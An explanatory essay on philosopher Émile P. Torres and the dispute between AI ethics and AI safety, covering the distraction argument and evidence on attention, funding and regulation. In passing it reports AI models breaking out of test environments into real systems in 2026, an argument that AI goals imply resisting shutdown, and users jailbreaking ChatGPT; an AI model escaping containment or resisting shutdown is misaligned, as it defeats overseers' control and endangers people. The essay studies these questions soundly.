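# Émile P. Torres on AI ethics, AI safety and present-day harms

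## Who Torres is, and what divides AI ethics from AI safety

Émile P. Torres is an American philosopher and intellectual historian who writes about how people have imagined human extinction and whether it would be bad. For ten years Torres, who uses they/them pronouns, belonged to the community of researchers who try to prevent extinction. They are now among that community's harshest critics. With the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others, Torres argues that warnings of human extinction from AI draw attention and money away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance and exploited labour. They also argue that the people who issue these warnings share an ideology with the people racing to build the technology. Researchers who work on extinction risk dispute both claims. People usually describe this disagreement as one between two fields, AI ethics and AI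 safety.

### Torres and Gebru

In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) recounts coming to the subject around 2006 by reading *The Singularity Is Near*, in which the computer scientist Ray Kurzweil forecasts technological change so fast that it permanently transforms human life. Torres was alarmed at first. In an earlier book Kurzweil had given a planet at Earth's stage only a "better than even chance" of coming through, and Torres wondered whether anyone should develop such technologies at all. Kurzweil's view that nobody can stop science eventually persuaded them that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) was coming anyway, so one might as well embrace it. Ten years after reading the book, they were working as a research assistant on Kurzweil's sequel. Torres now rejects the premise that superintelligence is inevitable.

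In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) dates their active years in the movement to 2009–2019 and cites a 2023 survey that ranked them the sixth most prolific contributor to the literature on existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced that term in 2002. His wider definition covers both human extinction and any permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, and much of Torres's later criticism focuses on the second part. "A lot of my work was on AI safety," Torres said on a 2024 podcast, Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, adding that they had since moved towards AI ethics and social justice.

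*Is the End Nigh?*, from the podcast Planet: Critical, introduces Torres as a former advocate of longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. Torres objects to longtermism partly because of who gets to choose that future. They told Hendrix that the future longtermists and their allies want is a kind of tyranny, because white men at elite universities and in Silicon Valley planned it with almost no reference to what indigenous communities, Muslims, feminists or disabled people might want, and now mean to bring it about for everybody.

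Torres has published four books, according to The Nation's *Émile Torres* (2026), the latest being *Human Extinction: A History of the Science and Ethics of Annihilation* (2024). In a 2025 journal article, *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, they sort views on extinction into three families. "Equivalence" views hold that extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about. "Further-loss" views also count the loss of everything that later generations would have had or done. "Pro-extinctionist" views hold that our disappearance would be an improvement. Torres has also written a newsletter, *Realtime Techpocalypse*, since mid-2025. In *Humor and Dread*, Torres (2026) reported talks with about fifteen academics and activists about founding an institute to oppose the movement Torres left. A book on that movement has been more or less finished since April, but Bloomsbury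 will not publish it before spring 2028.

Gebru is known for research on algorithmic bias and founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). She also speaks about the labour behind AI. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher who appeared on the podcast with Torres, recalled a lecture in which Gebru said that data annotators, who prepare the material AI systems learn from, earn very little and have to look at disturbing content.

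In 2024 Gebru and Torres published a paper on TESCREAL, an acronym Torres had coined for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. They treat the seven as one movement whose goal is a future of "posthuman" beings spread across space. On DAIR's page for the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace the ideals behind the pursuit of AGI (AI that matches people across most tasks) to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. Torres now uses the word more loosely, for the dominant worldview of Silicon Valley, but told Hendrix that many employees of the AI companies reject these ideas or do not know how close their work is to them.

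### What each field asks

Suppose a company uses a language model to sort job applications. A researcher in AI ethics would ask whether the model marks down women or minority applicants, who labelled its training data and how much they were paid, and what an applicant can do about a wrong decision. A researcher in AI safety would ask whether the model does what its makers intend, how anyone could check, and what would happen if a far more capable system with the same flaws acted on its own.

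AI ethics is research and advocacy on the social harms of AI, mostly from systems already in use. AI safety is research on preventing AI from causing serious harm, though in this debate the term mainly refers to work on loss of control and human extinction. Its central problem is alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers, or humanity, intend. Torres disputes whose intentions the systems would be made to match.

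Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) write in *Views on AI aren't binary* that the two sides disagree partly because they estimate probabilities differently. People on the safety side generally think that, if the technology keeps developing, someone will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. People on the ethics side have tended to put the chance of that near zero for the foreseeable future. This difference affects, among other things, how urgent the matter looks to each side and whether each believes the other is arguing in good faith.

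The fields also differ in their values and origins. Safety research leans utilitarian and counts future generations among the people to protect, while ethics research gives priority to those who already bear most of the burden. AI ethics came out of work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science, while AI safety in its present form belongs largely to a close-knit community that set out to reduce existential risk. Bristow and colleagues note that researchers in the two fields have often had little contact and so talk past one another.

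### The letters of spring 2023

These tensions had existed for several years before the wider public heard of them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. Other researchers who were also working to reduce the harms of AI attacked the letter for focusing on speculative dangers and neglecting damage the industry was already doing.

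On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a single sentence that called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a "global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no measures, so people who agreed on little else could sign it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever all signed. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) describes them as the three most cited living scientists in the field.

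Torres answered on Twitter. In the edited version that HOLO printed in *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (2023), they said that elites care about extinction because it would affect them too, and that harms to marginalised people that fall short of extinction never attract such signatures. Torres then described two cases in which marginalised groups lose. If AGI kills everyone, these groups die with the rest. If resources go heavily into preventing "hypothetical AGI dystopias", they will "continue to be ignored". The second case assumes that effort spent on one problem reduces the effort available for the other, which people on the safety side contest.

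### Are there two camps?

The exchange over the letters established an image of AI ethics and AI safety as two hostile camps. Bristow and colleagues describe that image only to argue that it is a caricature. People who work on AI also disagree about whether companies should release their models openly, whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, and how much say anyone has over the technology's course, and their answers don't divide them into the same two camps. Other groups include accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, security professionals, and much of the world outside the rich countries. The two supposed camps also agree that technology companies usually fail to take ethics seriously, and they support many of the same proposals for regulation.

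The vocabulary makes things worse. If "safety" refers only to extinction, a biased policing tool doesn't count as a safety problem, even for the person police arrest because of it. Calling bias and inequality "near-term" is also misleading, because they will last a long time, and the label suggests that people who worry about them are short-sighted. The dispute was heated enough that Bristow and colleagues withheld part of their reference list to protect individuals. They rely on examples and published positions rather than a survey, so they show that many people belong to neither camp, but not how many belong to one.

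In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) challenge the boundary between AI ethics and AI safety. They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Under this definition, the field covers bias, surveillance and the concentration of private power as well as bioterrorism and rogue agents. Many safety researchers would accept the definition. The phrase "unintended and harmful behavior", from an influential 2016 research agenda, fits a biased classifier as well as a machine out of control. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that in practice the same researchers often reserve the term "AI safety" for catastrophes from future systems and treat bias or privacy as marginal.

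Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue partly that work on both sorts of harm is continuous, and the methods support this. Testing whether a model will write hate speech and testing whether it will explain how to make a dangerous chemical both show what harmful output it can produce. Interpretability research, which examines a model's internal computations, might detect a model that deceives its users or one that discriminates in a way its answers do not reveal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want political discussions of AI safety to include researchers on both kinds of harm. But they are arguing about which concept of AI safety would be best, so a critic could accept their definition and still complain that the existing field neglects the people AI harms now.

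Torres distinguishes AI safety from AI ethics by its history. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, writes that the field grew out of the study of existential risk and that its ultimate aim, "as traditionally conceived", is the posthuman future that the TESCREAL movement wants. On this account, an "aligned" superintelligence is one that delivers that future. Expanding the field to cover more kinds of harm would not change that aim. Bristow and colleagues had already offered a response to this problem, using the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept and a conception. People can share the concept of justice, for example, and disagree about what is just. The ideas that Torres attacks belong to one conception of AI safety, and somebody who rejects it can keep the concept and adopt a different conception. Torres's qualifier, "as traditionally conceived", leaves room for this.

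### The quarrel in late 2026

Warnings that AI could cause human extinction became mainstream news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on X that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent.

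Hubinger had been posting such warnings for years, as Newton (2026) points out in *The AI safety vibe shift*, but circumstances had changed. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the OpenAI incident.

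Within days, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same objection that had been raised in 2023. He defended Coxon against false stories about his career, but Marcus (2026) also complained in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that AI was already causing harm and that a constant focus on "end-of-the-world fantasies" had made matters worse.

Torres first complained about the publicity. On 23 September they wrote that AI safety had "officially gone mainstream", thanks to "what appears to be" a coordinated effort among TESCREAL people to publicise the resignation, and linked to a Wall Street Journal report as support. Coxon had said that his fears were no "marketing stunt". A campaign, if there was one, would explain how the warning spread but would have no bearing on whether it was true. The summer's break-outs had also given the public separate reasons to listen.

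By November Torres had widened the complaint, accusing journalists of giving a platform to Bostrom, Coxon and others without knowing what sort of future the movement has in mind. The companies say that a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone. Torres replies that one aligned with the TESCREAL worldview would probably also end our species, by replacing it, and calls that worldview "an immediate, grave danger to the future of humanity". Torres had said something similar to Hendrix in 2024, but now gives the idea more weight. In May 2023 Torres had described AGI dystopias as hypothetical and a drain on resources. Three years later they were themselves warning of extinction, though from a cause other than misalignment.

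Torres still worries about whose needs come first. On 3 December Torres (2026) warned in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics* that utilitarians at the AI companies might persuade policymakers to grant AI models moral standing, which would provide an "ethical" pretext for putting human needs second.

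## The argument that extinction warnings draw attention from present harms

The complaint that Torres posted in May 2023 is part of a longer argument made in several texts by Torres, Gebru and people who agree with them. The argument, usually called the distraction argument, is that attention to existential risk from AI reduces the attention, money or regulation that present harms get. The full argument has five steps.

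1. AI already does serious harm. Gebru and three co-authors called the harms "real and present" in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*.
2. That harm falls mainly on marginalised people. Gebru and Torres make this claim in their 2024 paper about both the environmental cost of large models and their unsafe outputs, as Jaiswal (2025) reports in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.
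3. Attention, money and regulation are limited. Torres's posts assume this, and their allies state it outright. Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix that policymakers keep putting off solvable problems because their time is short, then lose more of it to people who come to talk about speculative risks.
4. Extinction warnings take a large share. Gebru and her co-authors wrote that hype about powerful AI "steers the discourse" towards imagined machine minds. Their allies go further: Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, write that AI safety has overshadowed AI ethics and shifted political attention away from harms the public suffers now.
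5. So the people AI harms now lose. Torres drew this conclusion in the posts.

The argument is much weaker if the total amount of attention can grow. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who works mostly on the safety side, explains why in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). If newspapers and funders set aside a fixed amount for the social consequences of AI, then more for safety means less for ethics. But warnings of extinction might also make them care more about AI in general, and some of the new interest could reach research on bias. Häggström calls this an empirical question. Some resources are plainly fixed in the short run, though, such as the hours in a legislator's week, which is the sort of limit Ahmed had in mind.

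Gebru and Torres also make a version of the argument that doesn't assume a fixed amount of attention. A company that describes AGI as a safety problem, they argue, can present itself as a guardian of humanity's future while it makes unsafe products, centralises power and escapes accountability. Silva and Oduro offer some support. Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the model capabilities that would require the company to act. Most cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but most don't require action if a model systematically disadvantages Black users in housing or employment. Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks do cover discrimination.

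Torres's remark about elites may well explain why famous people sign warnings of extinction and not other warnings, but it has no bearing on the size of the risk. The two cases in the posts also leave out a third, in which the danger was real and the money averted it, so marginalised people survived along with everyone else. Torres rules out this case by calling the dystopias "hypothetical". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million can safely ignore it, but not someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade.

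### The Stochastic Parrots authors and the pause letter

Gebru had made a similar complaint two months earlier. The Future of Life Institute's letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models that she wrote with Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four objected to how the institute used it.

They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, and pointed out that they had proposed these themselves in 2021, in a passage quoted in Fox Business's *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. But they complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the useful parts. Axbom's *I also urge you to read this just-published message* (2023) quotes their view that it is "dangerous to distract ourselves" with fantasies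 of an AI utopia or apocalypse. They wrote that the harms follow from what people and corporations do when they deploy automated systems, so regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

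The four authors object to promises of utopia as much as to warnings of apocalypse. By their reasoning, a chief executive who promises that AI will cure every disease distracts the public as badly as one who warns that it will kill everybody. Their complaint is broader than the one in Torres's posts, and many safety researchers could accept part of it, since they also distrust the industry's promises.

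### Harms on record

The evidence that AI does harm now is strong. The evidence about who suffers most is more mixed.

Silva and Oduro list several cases of bias. In one, an algorithm already used in health care referred too few Black patients for treatment. In another, Joy Buolamwini and Gebru found that face-analysis software made more errors for some combinations of race and gender than for others. More recently, researchers found that language models showed covert racism based on the dialect a person wrote in. These cases fit the argument well because the people harmed belong to groups that already face discrimination.

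The data annotators in Gebru's lecture are the standard example of exploited labour, but the industry also uses unpaid work. In August 2025 Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, acknowledged that developers were already training large models on copyrighted material "without consent or compensation". *Extraction by Design* (2025), a journal editorial, reports that the commission then shocked authors and artists by suggesting that the law could treat this as fair use. Not all of those authors and artists are poor, so the case is clearer evidence of exploitation than of a burden falling on the marginalised.

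Surveillance data can get people killed when armies act on it. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), the journalist Branko Marcetic cites reporting on Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza to pick out suspected militants from surveillance data on residents. Marcetic also describes how the US military killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls. Staff at US Central Command had reportedly fed intelligence into Maven, a tool made by the company Palantir, which cut the time needed to choose targets from hours to minutes. They wrongly assumed that Maven would catch any errors.

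Another of Marcetic's examples fits the argument less well. In spring 2026 an American military analyst used a chatbot to write a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship. The report falsely listed parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and military planes had taken off to help intercept the ship before officials noticed the error. Marcetic uses the incident to argue that people obsessed with superintelligence are overlooking flawed software that is already in use. But the incident nearly caused a war between nuclear powers, which would have threatened rich and poor alike. It could therefore serve as an example for both AI ethics and AI safety, because it involved both a present harm and a catastrophic risk.

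### Building for a defined task

As a remedy, Gebru and Torres want developers to give up on systems that can supposedly do anything and build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. They reason that engineers test a product against its intended use, so if nobody has defined that use, nobody can design a test that shows where the product is safe.

Jenna Burrell, an editor of the journal issue that carried the paper, gave Hendrix disease diagnosis as an example. Suppose a hospital wants software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays of adults. The developers know what goes in, what answers can come out and who the patients are. They can collect X-rays from 1,000 people who definitely have the disease and count how many the software misses. Say it misses 60, or 6 percent. They can then divide the patients into groups and count again. If 750 of them belong to the ethnic majority and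 250 to a minority, and the software misses 30 in each group, the rates are 4 percent and 12 percent. Anyone who looked only at the overall figure would have missed a threefold difference. The hospital now has a good reason to keep the software away from patients until the developers have fixed it. (A real trial would also count false alarms among healthy people.)

Suppose the hospital gives its staff a general language model. One doctor shows it an X-ray, another asks it for a drug dose, and a nurse uses it to translate bad news for a patient's family. The developers can test each of these uses, but they can't list every use in advance, so they can't infer from passed tests that the next request will be safe. Gebru and Torres add that the datasets behind such models are so large that developers are less likely to document or understand them.

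One objection is that the hospital could run the general model on the same 1,000 X-rays and count its misses in the same way. Anybody can test a general system for a particular job once they have chosen the job. It is harder to limit the system to that job. A busy doctor who has found the model good at X-rays may start trusting it about doses.

A system with a narrow task can also be unfair, as the health algorithm that failed Black patients was. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, finds that generative AI fails in many of the same ways as the older automated systems used by banks, employers and courts. It also describes how such systems concentrate power among those who deploy them. Faults are easier to find when the task is narrow, but somebody still has to look for them, and somebody has to be able to withdraw the tool.

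### Is the danger real, and how near is it?

Häggström thinks the dispute depends mostly on whether AI could cause our extinction. Meredith Whittaker, whom he describes as an AI ethicist, has called the idea "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". He agrees that if she is right, there is a strong case for moving resources elsewhere, but he thinks it is a mistake to try to silence people working on the problem if she is wrong.

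Häggström's own case for taking the danger seriously has three premises: someone could build a machine far better than humans at the kinds of thinking needed to take over the world, this could happen fairly soon, and the machine may develop goals very different from ours unless its makers take great care. To support the last premise, he argues that intelligence doesn't bring good values with it, and that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to avoid being switched off and to gather resources. He admits that nobody has proved this, but complains that ethicists who dismiss the danger rarely explain which premise is false.

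The complaint is fair, but a critic could grant all three premises and still want the next million dollars to go to present harms, because a danger can be real without anyone knowing how to reduce it. Häggström himself writes that nobody has yet presented a convincing plan for alignment. Ahmed's point about tractable problems is relevant because people have already proposed solutions to many present harms. A government could try these solutions and keep the ones that work, judging them by results it can measure soon, such as a hospital's missed diagnoses.

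Häggström would presumably answer that the lack of a plan is a reason to slow down, which he says many safety researchers now want. The two sides are closer on this point than they sound, because a company that built only tools for defined tasks, as Gebru and Torres propose, would not be trying to build the machine in his first premise. Their remedy would therefore lower the risk of extinction, whether or not they believe that risk is real.

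*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after Torres's posts, argues that reducing the harm existing systems were already doing should come first, because people could start on it at once. It notes that most signatories of the extinction statement probably thought runaway AI was still some way off and needed a scientific advance that nobody could predict.

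Häggström replies that the expected time until transformative AI has shrunk. A well-known 2020 analysis gave a median estimate of about three decades, but by mid-2024 many forecasts were for less than ten years. He argues that it makes no sense to call something "long-term" if leading experts think it may happen this decade, and he wants people to drop the label. The break-ins by AI models in the summer of 2026, which Anthropic examined that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, have made it even harder to separate present from future harm.

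Häggström's own essay offers sceptics some support. He notes that forecasts get shorter the closer one comes to San Francisco. Perhaps people there know more, or perhaps they have talked one another into it. Ahmed's phrase "manufactured urgency" suits forecasts better than break-ins that have already happened. But the break-ins are still a long way from extinction, and no forecast is needed to recognise the harm to someone who loses a job or a medical referral to a biased system today.

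### Calls for the other side to be quiet

When Häggström began his essay, he expected to find ethicists and safety researchers accusing each other equally of stealing attention. Instead, he found that the calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from ethicists. The safety researchers he talked to almost never objected to ethicists' work, but they did object to being told that their own work was harmful and should stop.

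His evidence is his reading and his conversations, not a count, and there are exceptions. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked on television in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that once we are extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". It would be hard to hear this as encouragement to raise those issues, though it isn't a demand for silence. Torres's allies can also argue that a well-funded field has no need to tell its critics to be quiet. Jacob Metcalf, the other editor of the journal issue, made a related point to Hendrix, asking how much "oxygen" was going to congressional fellowships that effective altruists and longtermists pay for.

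Häggström's most serious accusation is that Gebru and Torres made a "malicious cut" to a Geoffrey Hinton quotation in their 2024 paper. Rolling Stone had asked Hinton in 2023 about the language-model risks that Gebru had written about. Hinton answered that he thought a more serious threat was that digital intelligence might overtake humans and replace them as the "apex intelligence", "even though bias and discrimination are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Gebru and Torres omit those last 14 words. Silva and Oduro, writing two years later, end the quotation at the same place.

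The missing words don't change Hinton's ranking, and an author who cared only about the ranking might omit them without malice. But a reader of the short version could easily think Hinton had dismissed bias, when he had called it urgent. Those words are especially important to include if the purpose is to show what safety advocates think of present harms.

Gebru's colleague Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's AI ethics team, had a better objection to Hinton, based on his conduct. She told Fortune (2023) she was upset that he hadn't spoken up during his decade in a position of power at the company, especially after Google forced Gebru out in 2020. Someone who shares her view could read the full quotation and still ask why he took so long to show urgency.

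### Other causes and a possible alliance

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, finds it odd that people make the distraction argument about AI when they rarely make it about anything else. Hardly anyone says that we shouldn't discuss health care because it distracts from climate change. Nobody objects to articles about police incompetence on the ground that the police are also corrupt, and if those articles are popular, editors will probably want more about corruption too. Byrnes suspects that the dispute is really about status. The best-known people warning of extinction and the best-known campaigners against bias are mostly different people, and accepting one group's warning raises its standing on everything else.

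There may be some truth in this, but the comparison works only for someone who believes in both problems. Anyone who agrees with Whittaker thinks extinction is an imaginary danger, and would reasonably find warnings about it a nuisance when trying to draw attention to a real one. People do complain about distraction in other fields, too, when those responsible for a problem get to choose the subject. Environmentalists have said for years that the oil company BP promoted the personal "carbon footprint" to turn attention from producers to their customers. Gebru and Torres make a similar charge when they say that AI companies use talk of safety to evade accountability. This is a reasonable charge against an executive who signs a statement on extinction and then carries on building AI, but it is much less convincing against Coxon, who resigned, or an academic with nothing to sell.

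The blogger Scott Alexander had already proposed an alliance in December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Users had quickly found ways to make it produce racist slurs or instructions for cooking methamphetamine, despite OpenAI's attempts to prevent this. In a passage that Häggström quotes with approval, Alexander wrote that people who want less racist AI and people who don't want AI to kill them should get on the same side at once, because they shared the problem that "the world's leading AI companies do not know how to control their AIs".

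This argument is persuasive about the slurs. It is less persuasive about the annotators, whose low pay has nothing to do with a failure to control a model, or the writers whose books developers took without asking. Better control could even make surveillance worse, since a government that wants to track its critics would prefer software that reliably follows instructions. Torres's question about whose intentions an aligned system is supposed to follow therefore matters in practice. Researchers from both fields could still campaign together for outside testing and for disclosure of what goes into a model, but they would need to agree separately on who gets to direct it.

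## Whether attention, money and regulation have been diverted

Whether extinction warnings have diverted attention, money or regulation from present harms is a question of cause and effect. They could have diverted one and not the others, because newspapers, foundations and parliaments allocate their resources differently. In each case, the answer depends partly on whether the pool of resources is fixed or the warnings help to enlarge it, a distinction Häggström drew.

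Suppose society spends 100 units of effort a year on the dangers of AI, with 10 going to safety and 90 to ethics, and that safety's share then rises to 40 percent.

| | Whole pool | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| After, if the pool stays the same | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| After, if it grows 1.5 times | 150 | 60 | 90 |
| After, if it doubles | 200 | 80 | 120 |

If AI ethics' share of the pool falls from 90% to 60%, the pool must grow to 1.5 times its original size (0.9 / 0.6) for ethics to receive as much as before. Ethics receives less if the pool grows by less than that, and more if it grows by more.

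In the last row, the warnings may have left ethics with less than it would otherwise have had, even though its total grew. If ChatGPT would have doubled the pool anyway, and safety would have kept its 10 percent without the warnings, ethics would have had 180 units instead of 120. A before-and-after comparison can't reveal that sort of loss, but an experiment can, because the researchers decide who sees the warnings.

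### Public attention

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments online between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and the rest in Britain. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about present harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later studies they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened.

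The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not lower ratings of its capability to cause present harms. Those ratings rose by 0.18 in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 rise was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

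One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction. But the larger third study found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, too small to distinguish from zero. Half of the second study's participants were British and all of the third's were American, which might explain the discrepancy, though that is a guess. Hoes says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

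An earlier experiment, which Häggström cites, suggested that warnings might even increase support for action on present-day harms. In 2023 Friedrich asked 82 people about AI safety and AI bias in varying order. Those who answered the safety questions first were more supportive of policies against bias, with an effect of 0.23. Asking about bias first had no significant effect on support for safety policies. With only 82 respondents, the result could easily be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that thinking about one problem reduces concern about the other.

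The distraction argument is about what people do when they have to choose between two kinds of harm, and rating scales don't test this well because someone can give both ten out of ten. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025, giving each person 15 questions. Each question showed four messages about AI, drawn from a set of 18 on six themes, and respondents picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. It is therefore unlikely to be crowding the other themes out of people's minds.

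The result supports Torres less than it first appears to, because messages about inequality also did badly and none of the six themes was bias or surveillance. Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and communications groups that want stronger AI regulation, including regulation to prevent catastrophe, and they recommend campaigning on jobs and children to get it. They also report that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when stories about suicides linked to chatbots became prominent. The 2023 extinction statement had produced no comparable rise.

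Experiments on the public can't show how funders, editors and legislators behave. An editor has one front page and a committee can hold only a limited number of hearings, so they have to choose between topics in a way that survey respondents can avoid. They also hear from lobbyists and colleagues for years, which influences them very differently from reading five headlines once. All these experiments took place before Coxon's resignation in September 2026 brought extinction warnings a much larger audience.

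Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, used to make the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared, he wrote that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thinks the evidence has gone against the argument, both on individual opinions and on the coalitions that influence policy. In his view, the two coalitions have often benefited from each other since 2023, although they are generally unwilling to work together.

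### Money

The critics have a good case that safety research is well funded. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. OpenAI has also offered grants since 2023 for work on aligning superhuman systems.

The funding figures for AI ethics are older and less complete. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without giving a timetable. Subtracting one sum from the other would be a mistake, because the earlier figure is one foundation's spending on one field and this one is a joint promise. Neither includes funding from governments, universities and companies, so they can't be used to calculate the shares that the pool model needs.

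Ahmed and her co-authors focus more on how the money built a field. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) describes four ways in which the community developed and spread its ideas: online community-building (including web forums and career advice), forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Ahmed told Hendrix that the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, who later went to prison for fraud, was giving away large sums. His FTX Future Fund sometimes paid for computer science professors to spend a semester on research instead of teaching. Ahmed said the professors saw this as an ordinary grant and didn't look into the ideology behind it.

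Her example shows how a funder can recruit people who have no particular interest in its worldview. Whether AI ethics lost anything depends on what the professors would otherwise have done. It lost a semester's research from any professor who would have studied biased lending software, but nothing from one who would have taught databases.

Metcalf's example, the congressional fellowships, is stronger because it concerns legislators' time, which is hard to expand. These fellowships place people with relevant expertise in the offices of American legislators. Metcalf told Hendrix that their funders spend $10 million a year on them, but gave no source for the figure. A fellow adds to a senator's staff but not to the senator's time, and one who cares mostly about extinction may well influence how the senator uses that time. A researcher could test this by comparing the bills and hearings of offices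 that had such fellows with those of similar offices that didn't. Without such a comparison, the $10 million is evidence of an attempt to influence Congress, but not of what Congress neglected as a result.

The most direct attempt to find out whether ethics organisations lost money dates from late 2023, when Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself closer to the safety side, looked at grants from two large foundations. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Its support for Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. These grants make a sudden collapse in funding very unlikely. They can't rule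 out the hidden loss in the pool model, because the foundations might have given even more without the warnings. Grunewald also noted that foundations can take months to change course.

Besides funding, his review considered new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of AI ethicists and a comparison with environmentalism. When searches about existential risk from AI rose, searches for most ethics topics did not clearly change, though those for copyright fell somewhat and those for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by a similar amount. Several prominent ethicists, including Bender and Whittaker, gained followers faster during or just after the publicity of spring 2023. The comparison with environmentalism supported his case less, because he suspected that the few people who care only about problems such as habitat loss complain that climate change gets all the attention.

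He considered each kind of evidence weak by itself but persuasive in combination, and he concluded that the question of distraction mattered little. He argued that people would stop arguing about distraction if they agreed on how large the risks were, and that they may never settle the question while they disagree so strongly about the risks. This seems right about most of the quarrel online. It is less helpful to a foundation that believes in both problems, which still has to divide its budget and would like to know whether a grant for one will attract or drive away money for the other.

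### Regulation

The best evidence of diversion in government comes from the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. Three of its four discussions of risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth combined threats to democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were the best place to deal with present harms. This division of labour is reasonable if those processes work, but otherwise it leaves present harms unaddressed.

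*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called fears of human extinction from AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The near-term dangers the committee listed were cyberattacks, terrorist content, disinformation and material showing the sexual exploitation of children. Politicians can therefore accept the distraction argument and still leave out the discrimination that Gebru and Torres want them to notice.

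California is a better comparison, because its governor has had to decide on bills of both kinds. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that in 2024 Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He said the vetoed bill could burden the state's AI companies and overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as disruptive.

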